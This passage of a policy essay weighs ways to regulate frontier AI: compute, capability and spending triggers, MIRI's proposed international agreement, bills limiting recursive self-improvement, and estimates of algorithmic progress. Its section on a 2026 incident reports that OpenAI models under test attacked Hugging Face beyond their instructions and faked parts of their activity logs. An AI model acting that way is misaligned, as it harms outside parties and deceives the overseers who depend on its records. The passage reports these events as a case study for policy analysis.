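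The legislator would also have to say how hard the tester must try. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test what an attacker with given resources could make a model do in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of its abilities, which is increasingly hard to find. A rule might specify five programmers, $100,000 of inference compute and three months. This would give every developer a comparable task. The regulator would still need to revise the numbers as inference became cheaper, much as it must revise a compute threshold.

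Pre-training loss is another possible trigger. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

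Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when pre-training algorithms improve, so it needs no separate correction for them. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

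### Rules for companies

Company-based regulation would place duties on an organisation because of its size or activities, and apply them to all its work. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance. SB 53 already does this in part, with extra duties for frontier developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. Anthropic's framework does too, by counting revenue and research spending. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, few enough for an agency to know each one well. A new California bill, reported in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), would go further and target the five fastest-moving developers.

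Several risks come from a company as a whole more than from any one of its models. Weak security can expose everything the company has trained. Staff may use a powerful model internally for months before its release, and a model that helps design its successors can add to the danger without much training compute of its own. McCandlish wants regulators to consider how fast AI is accelerating research, which they could learn far more easily from a company's research operations than from the size of one training run. Rules that apply to a whole company are also harder to avoid by dividing training into stages or spreading a capability across several models.

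A company's size is an even more indirect sign of danger than training compute. A small company with an efficient method would escape the rules, and a large company might face heavy duties for harmless products. Company rules also become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's parameters. The developer may still have duties, but thousands of others can then modify and run the model. Rules for companies therefore work better for capabilities that only a few developers have than for those that have spread.

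### Rules for deployed systems and cloud providers

Goemans and colleagues propose further rules to match how capability grows. To address gains from scaffolds, they combine rules for companies with system governance, which would cover products built on frontier models, and agent governance, which would cover how people delegate work to AI agents and how those agents interact. For gains from inference compute, they recommend rules for companies and for the cloud services that run the models.

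Cloud rules make sense because a large inference campaign needs many chips. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed could produce about 300 billion tokens a day, enough for three million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. Real systems are usually slower, but a provider would still notice a customer renting that many chips and could check who the customer was without reading every prompt. This check would miss someone who needed only a few hundred attempts, or who ran published parameters on private hardware.

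Rules for deployed systems also need a way to exclude harmless ones. Most products built on frontier models do not extend what those models can do, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, and many scaffolds add only standard tools. A law that covered every such product would burden thousands of harmless businesses, and people who build systems for criminal purposes would ignore it. Goemans and colleagues also accept that some of the legal, practical and technical obstacles to their proposals may prove insurmountable. Their argument for strengthening society's general defences matters partly for this reason, since those defences can work against systems that no regulator has identified.

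### Comparing the triggers

California has written down what it wants from a trigger. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the criteria for the yearly review of SB 53's definitions. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell if the law covers them before they train or deploy a model, how complex that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consider stakeholders' views and definitions used elsewhere. The three practical tests give different results for compute, capability and spending:

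| Trigger | Known before training? | Simple to determine? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, although later training can push a model over the threshold | Fairly simple, once the law says what to count | Yes, with hardware or billing records |
| Capability | No, only a forecast is possible | No, the result depends on the tests and the effort | Partly, if outsiders can use the model |
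| Company spending | Yes, if the law uses the previous year's accounts | Fairly simple, once the law defines AI spending | Yes, with audited accounts |

Training compute is harder to verify than its defenders often suggest. An inspector with hardware records can check a developer's total, but outsiders have to guess. McCandlish's remark that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute is evidence that these guesses can be badly wrong. Nesov, who makes detailed estimates from chip supplies and prices, had guessed that the Opus 4 models first took about 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware involved.

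Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, but after its release anyone with access can repeat a test without seeing the company's records. An outside tester can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model has none.

Defenders of compute thresholds mainly reply that capability is known only after training and that the result depends on how hard someone tests. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of independent attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing a success, and one who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance. Two honest testers could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of a legal limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that compute, by contrast, lets a legislator aim at a level of performance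 in advance, while allowing for "occasional surprising leaps".

The reply is convincing for duties that must begin before or during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. It is less convincing for duties that begin at release, since by then the developer can run tests. The statute allows a decision made before deployment, though it encourages earlier ones. If a law fixed the number of attempts and the tools available, testers would also disagree less, but they would miss anything that takes more effort to find.

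A trigger based on spending does best on these practical tests. A company knows what it spent last year before it starts training, and an auditor can check the figure. Spending also includes the cost of researchers and experiments, so a company that replaced larger training runs with better algorithms would stay covered. But someone must decide what counts as AI research, especially in a company with many other products, and the total gives almost no information about any particular model.

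None of the three tests is about danger, so a trigger could pass them all and still select the wrong models. Another part of the section partly fills this gap by directing the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" matched to models at the frontier of AI development. McCandlish's disclosure is directly relevant to that duty, but it came late in the process. The California Department of Technology had said it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026.

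A regulator can use different triggers for different duties. In the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler defend, spending could replace compute as the first filter or be used alongside it. The regulator would still need a way to cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model. The European Commission, for example, has the power to designate models below its threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

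In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how good the models were at hacking and had switched off some of their safety filters. According to KQED, OpenAI had not told them to break into another company. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with the test.

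SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

KQED attributes the gap to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations and its definition of harm, which requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. According to IT之家, McCandlish instead said the incident fell outside the law because the law relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

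The official statements fit KQED's explanation better. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That exclusion depends on the kind of incident and would apply to a model of any size. LexBlog puts the law's standard for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody has reported anything close to that at Hugging Face. Mission Local says SB 53 also failed to cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta. The law's definition of harm explains all these cases, however much compute each model took.

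McCandlish's explanation could still matter for one part of the law. According to Mission Local, developers must report dangerously deceptive behaviour if it happens outside an evaluation. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had no duty to report this deception if the exclusion covers everything that happens during a test. But the test was meant to measure hacking, so if the exclusion covers only the behaviour that a test is designed to produce, the faked logs might have been reportable, provided they also showed a serious enough risk and the models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot check that last condition. The compute threshold may therefore have been an additional barrier to reporting, but lowering it would not by itself have made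 the attack on Hugging Face reportable.

California's proposed reforms would address both possible causes. The state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November, and the governor's office summarised its recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends wider incident reporting, which would help with the narrow definition of harm. It also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would make coverage depend less on the size of any one training run. Its other recommendations include limits on AI systems that develop their own successors.

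The incident also shows the limits of the alternatives to compute. A rule that applied only from public release would have missed the unreleased model. A capability trigger might have come too late, since OpenAI was still measuring the capability when the attack happened. Rules for products built by outsiders would not have applied to an internal test. A company-based rule would have covered OpenAI whatever it had spent on these models, and could have required safe testing before any release. But OpenAI would still have had no duty to tell the state about this incident unless the rule also changed the definition of a reportable incident.

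Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but it is plausible. Like SB 53, SB 1047 targeted the largest models, so its advantage would have come mainly from its broader duties, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". OpenAI had opposed both bills, but by August it was asking the state to make SB 53 stronger, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

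SB 53's narrow reporting rule is a particular problem because the law exists largely to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. It traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and argues that the state must now ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, the public relied on OpenAI and on investigators the company had admitted on its own terms. Mission Local reports that those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

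## The case for limiting the research that produces better algorithms

Compute thresholds and the alternative triggers leave developers free to look for better algorithms. A third group of proposals would restrict this research so that limits on compute keep working.

### Why a cap on training does not last

Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with current methods. The cap then has a thousandfold safety margin. If the compute needed for the dangerous model falls by a factor of g every year, the margin lasts for t years:

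t = log(1,000) / log(g)

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The margin lasts 6.3 years if g is 3 and about 20 months if g is 60.

Governments could then lower the cap, but a lower cap is harder to enforce. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If governments don't monitor groups of chips that small, they can't reliably enforce a cap below that figure. At a threefold yearly gain, the compute needed for the dangerous model would fall from 10^24 FLOP to that figure in 15 months. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett expects controlling AI through compute to become infeasible eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

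A fixed cap therefore eventually allows dangerous models, and lowering it to keep up with better algorithms eventually makes it unenforceable. Slowing the research helps more than lowering the cap. If g fell from 3 to 1.5, the original margin would last 17 years instead of 6.3. Making the cap ten times lower would add only 2.1 years, and sixteen chips could exceed that lower cap within a year. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

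Algorithmic research done under a cap on training compute also affects what happens when the cap ends. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year for five years and governments then lift the cap, a developer could repeat the largest earlier training run with 243 times as much effective compute. Capability could then jump suddenly after years of apparent restraint.

The calculation assumes that g stays constant, which may be too pessimistic. Some capabilities may need a minimum amount of compute regardless of the method. A cap would also keep models small, which would reduce the benefit of scale-dependent improvements. The cap alone might slow research if researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms.

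### MIRI's proposed agreement

The most detailed plan to restrict both compute and research comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

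The agreement addresses progress from larger training runs with its Strict Threshold, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, with about 5 × 10^24, were both near the frontier in 2025 and would have exceeded the Strict Threshold.

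Developers would need approval for training runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which training would be banned. The coalition would monitor the approved runs, so it could see what developers were achieving with better algorithms and lower the Strict Threshold if necessary. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the Strict Threshold to be more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with 10^24 FLOP about 15 months after its release.

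*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a separate limit that bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. This limit is most clearly useful for models that already exist. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's parameters and continue training it with reinforcement learning, without repeating the expensive pre-training. Under the general ban alone, a developer might argue that each new stage could use up to 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the separate limit allows.

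To catch undeclared training, the agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 15 days to reach 10^22. The chip limit therefore supports the ban much better than it supports the approval requirement, because someone with a small private cluster could easily do unapproved training in the range the coalition wants to monitor.

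The restrictions on research are meant to protect all these numbers. They cover research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second kind includes research on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate clusters, so a developer could combine groups of chips that are each small enough to avoid monitoring. The coalition would enforce the restrictions through legal bans, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

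The agreement has no comparable limit on inference compute. Users could still make an existing model more capable by letting it reason longer or by building better scaffolds, unless the research restrictions covered that work. Barnett accepts that governments might have to monitor inference if these gains became dangerous. But he would much rather prevent the training of dangerous models, since a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

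### Why waiting may remove the option

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that few governments are ready to sign such an agreement. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, therefore asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He lists 15 developments that would make this harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers four reversible, such as the refusal of some countries to accept inspections, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to unknown locations. He rates the other five, including continued algorithmic progress, almost impossible to reverse. Governments cannot make researchers forget a method once it has been published.

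That list also includes developing a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. Barnett's definition of such a model covers one that could substantially help to create a more dangerous successor. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers make many copies during training, and no known method lets them prove to a rival country that they have deleted every one. If such a model were developed, governments would therefore have to monitor inference as well as training.

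The developments also reinforce one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, so each smuggled chip matters more. Nobody knows when these trends will make restraint impossible, so Barnett advises governments to act early. He recommends tracking AI chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report capabilities, and beginning talks between the United States and China.

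None of these recommendations would slow algorithmic research today, although Barnett rates its results almost impossible to reverse. Governments that followed his advice would keep control of the chips, but the compute needed for a dangerous model would continue to fall. The advice is still useful because it would make a later agreement quicker to set up, and most of it is a small burden compared with a halt. But it preserves the option only for a limited time, which depends on how fast algorithms improve.

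### Limits on AI systems that do AI research

Some American politicians want narrower limits, aimed mainly at recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In November 2026 the office of the Governor of California recommended that the state have the power to cap its development and use. The recommendation defines the term as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". A law that used this definition could miss a company whose AI systems did nearly all the research while a few people approved the results.

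Xavier Becerra, who takes office as governor in January, has promised to act quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). State senator Josh Becker has already introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The announcement on Becker's website, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated 4 December 2026, but Focal News reports that he introduced the bill on Monday 7 December, the first day of the legislative session.

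According to that report, the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement. These companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on how much compute they used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures.

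A day later, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that the emergency office could intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models, or require a company to spend a percentage of its compute on reducing risks. It could also limit research on frontier models more generally, which might include work done by people. The difference between the two accounts matters because the permanent cap in the earlier one would slow companies from the start, while a conditional power would depend on officials recognising the danger in time.

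A cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement would also restrict companies less as their total compute grew. With a 10 per cent cap, a company that tripled its total compute could triple the compute it used for self-improvement. If its AI researchers also became twice as efficient, it could get six times as much research without breaking the rule. The quarterly reviews could correct for this, but only if the emergency office could measure how much research the compute was producing. Companies would also have to separate self-improvement from other work, even though the same model might write code for both customers and training runs.

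Other bills would temporarily stop this kind of research. California state senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a pause on recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that combines a temporary moratorium with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. In September, Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill in Congress to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

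Bans on self-improvement alone would not cover better algorithms that people found without AI's help, so they would slow algorithmic progress less than MIRI's agreement would. How much less depends on how much of the research AI systems do. McCandlish expects that share to grow, which would make the bans more effective. The bans could also keep broader limits possible. Barnett warns that rules for human researchers would become far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. An inspector can interview a few hundred scientists, but a company could run thousands of copies of a model that does the same work.

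### Defining and verifying forbidden research

Much of the research that makes AI more capable also has other uses. A method that trains models with less memory could help a hospital adapt a model to its own scans, but it could also help someone train a dangerous model on a small cluster. Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions would be narrow, and Barnett wants restrictions to focus on general-purpose capabilities. But Barnett leaves the exact scope open, and it would be hard to settle because a method developed for a specific purpose, such as analyzing hospital scans, can still be general.

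Compliance is also hard to verify, because algorithmic research doesn't need a large building or power supply. Barnett replies that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a secret government programme would struggle to recruit them unnoticed, and that regular interviews could reveal other secret projects. He concedes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes.

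Imperfect enforcement could still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, restrictions that halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale would reduce g from 3 to about 1.7, so the thousandfold margin would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3, even though some forbidden research continued. This argument is weaker for a single breakthrough than for a steady flow of small improvements, because one secret discovery could use up most of the margin.

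The restrictions would also limit free inquiry. Researchers who had done nothing wrong might have to report regularly to officials on their work. Universities and small companies would lose the most from a ban on efficiency research, because they can't afford to make up for weaker methods with more chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities and could create openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the current path is worse in that respect. Becker's approach has an advantage here, because limiting the largest companies' use of compute intrudes much less on academic freedom.

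### Rivals and the cost of delay

If one country restricts its researchers, others may overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the limits must be international. This is a serious problem for any strict state law, because even California, which is home to much of the industry, can't restrict research in China.

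Supporters of an agreement point to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The treaties suggest that rivals can agree to inspections if they fear an arms race enough. This precedent supports the chip limits more than the research limits, because inspectors can count chips much as they counted missiles. Barnett also accepts that an agreement would need credible threats, including, in extreme cases, military force against a country's AI projects. Enforcement could therefore cause a conflict.

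Slower progress would also delay medical, scientific and economic benefits, and better defences against existing AI systems. The American think tank IFP prefers to manage automated AI research while speeding up defensive and commercial uses. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, at least $84 million a year, and the centre to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. This approach keeps more of the benefits, but it relies on officials and defenders keeping up with what the research produces.

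Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Whether it would depends on how much a halt would reduce that chance. A reduction from 10 per cent to 5 would justify very large economic losses, while someone who puts the original risk at one in ten thousand would reasonably accept only far smaller ones. The size of the reduction depends partly on what researchers can do with the extra time. A long delay could be extremely valuable if they can learn to make advanced AI safe by studying existing models, but much of it would be wasted if they need more capable models to make progress.

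## How fast better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

How long any compute limit remains effective depends on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. Poor data explains part of this range, but researchers have also measured different things and called them all algorithmic progress.

Every estimate needs each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of what it can do. Developers often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long because the best models soon score close to the maximum. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes two ways to turn such data into a rate. The first is to choose a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and fit a line through those models to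 measure how steeply the compute falls. This often leaves only a handful of models to work with. The second is to fit a single formula for compute, date and performance to all the models at once, which uses more of the data but makes the result depend on the formula's assumptions.

How important algorithms appear also depends on the level of capability chosen. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easy level makes algorithms look less important, because developers could soon reach it just by adding compute to early models. A hard level makes algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

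### The estimate of threefold a year

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula to a dataset of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. They started with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow with the date:

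N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and n and d are the rates at which developers learned to use parameters and data more efficiently. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d even if a developer's actual compute stays the same.

The preferred version of the formula in a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues gave a doubling time of 8.4 months for effective compute (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a gain of 2.7× a year (about 1.8× to 6.3×). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2× to 6× a year from that study, although the study's data ends in 2023 and it deliberately left out post-training.

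The formula assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. In practice, some had better algorithms and data than others. Developers also adopted better methods at the same time as they increased their compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argues that the assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and Ho concedes that this may be a "devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. A later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate of 3× but widened the interval to 1.5×–64×.

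At the estimated rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues cautioned that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They suspected that some of the improvements worked only in large training runs.

### Estimates from newer models

The figure of 60 comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's proposed agreement, used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025. The paper measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For levels of the index five points apart, Scher drew a line showing how the compute needed to reach that level changed over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels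 with better data was a 57-fold fall.

The higher figure depends heavily on one level, 45 points on the index, where the line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year. That line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. Without the 45-point level, the weighted average would be about 25× a year.

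Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, surpassed it on most tests and took about a tenth of the compute to train. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold. But the newer model wrote out long reasoning before it answered, so it used many more tokens and cost more to run. Before post-training, the two models had very similar abilities.

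Critics of the estimate raised this last point in comments on Scher's post. If a small model matches a large one by reasoning for longer, its developer has replaced some training compute with inference compute, but the comparison attributes the whole saving to better training. Scher replies that inference usually costs little compared with a serious attacker's budget, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. This is a good reply when the question is about a compute threshold, because the law counts training compute and the attacker cares only about the result. Developers also increasingly tune their models for popular benchmarks, and test questions end up in training data. These two problems are harder to dismiss, and both make newer models look more efficient than they are.

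Scher therefore settled on about 20× a year, lower than the figure in the title, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×. One commenter who called the method unreliable still predicted that the compute needed to match a leading Chinese model of September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year.

Ho reviewed the evidence two months after Scher's post. His best guess is now a gain of about 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which he co-wrote, had given central estimates of 6×, 10× and 20× using three methods. Comparisons between individual models can give lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3, which used about the same amount of training compute five years earlier. Ho calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison. He also warns that no estimate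 fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes.

For models released since 2023, a rate of 10× or 20× has better support than 3× or 60×, but the intervals are so wide that a regulator could not safely rule out either extreme.

### Cheaper copies and better frontier models

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a known capability falls. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements add to the capabilities of the best models, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the capability is possible, can copy published methods and can train their models on the leader's outputs. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with models that nobody has trained, such as one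 that used 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2015.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) report both quantities in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and the individual model.

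Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5× a year. The smallest amount of compute that reached a fixed, fairly low score fell faster. It fell 50-fold among ten major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues added smaller developers, though they mention the second result only in passing. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, these falls amount to about 6× and 60× a year. Estimates from a single dataset can therefore cover almost the whole range from 3× to 60× a year.

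The low figure describes an average model, and the high one the most efficient model anyone had made. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single major developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. The record for the least compute therefore reflects shared progress, the best developer's private methods, specialised training and some errors in the data. A regulator still has reason to care about the record, because one developer could produce a dangerous model below a compute threshold.

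At the frontier, however, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance in the same data. The training compute of the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold between the first and last parts of the period, and Mertens and colleagues calculated that this increase could account for the entire improvement in the best score. Better algorithms had greatly reduced the compute small models needed to reach a given score, while adding comparatively little to the performance of the largest models.

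That finding is already out of date. The last frontier model in the data was GPT-4.5, which was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its successor GPT-5 probably took less compute to train and beats it on a range of tests. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which also suggests that algorithms now contribute much more at the frontier than in 2024.

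The faster catch-up progress is, the sooner a compute threshold stops covering a known danger. How soon new dangers appear depends on frontier progress, which is not necessarily as fast.

### Improvements that work only at scale

An efficiency gain of 22,000× in nine years is hard to explain if it came from ordinary refinements. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify its sources in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a method and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. The starting point was a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They tested five kinds of component:

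- the activation functions, which are simple operations inside each layer
- the way the model keeps track of word order
- the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers in the network within a workable range
- the schedule that changes the size of each adjustment during training
- the optimiser, which is the rule for making those adjustments

Most of the changes each saved less than half the compute. Together with the move from the LSTM (the standard architecture for language models before 2017) to the Transformer, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale.

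They then tested whether the gains grew with compute by training Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss that was easy to reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss that took more compute. A modern Transformer and one with the older components improved at almost the same rate, so the later refinements gave a roughly constant benefit.

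Suppose reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) with an old method and C^(−q) with a new one, where q is larger than p. For a developer who uses the new method with compute C, the efficiency gain f then grows with C:

f ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate the gain from better algorithms at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. They attributed 352× to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers and 3.7× to the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Everything else contributed about 2.6×. The total gain was 3,360×. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

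The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would change the total gain considerably, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent. They did not run experiments on data quality, and they left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. The evidence that the gains depend on scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact multiplier.

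If efficiency gains depend on scale, a single yearly rate can mislead small developers and anyone trying to regulate them. Suppose a new method is 80 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^23 FLOP, it is 640 times as efficient. A leading developer that quadruples its training compute every year would go from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP in five years and measure an eightfold gain, or about 1.5× a year, without any new invention. A small developer still training at 10^20 FLOP would see no gain over that period.

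The apparent rate also depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates how fast efficiency would have improved with compute held constant. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, which gave larger gains than the later version. For training runs that grew with the frontier, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. For runs that stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, or 1.9× a year, and most of that gain came from a single change, the switch to Transformers.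 Forethought concludes that a fixed cap on training compute would last longer than a rate of 3× a year implies.

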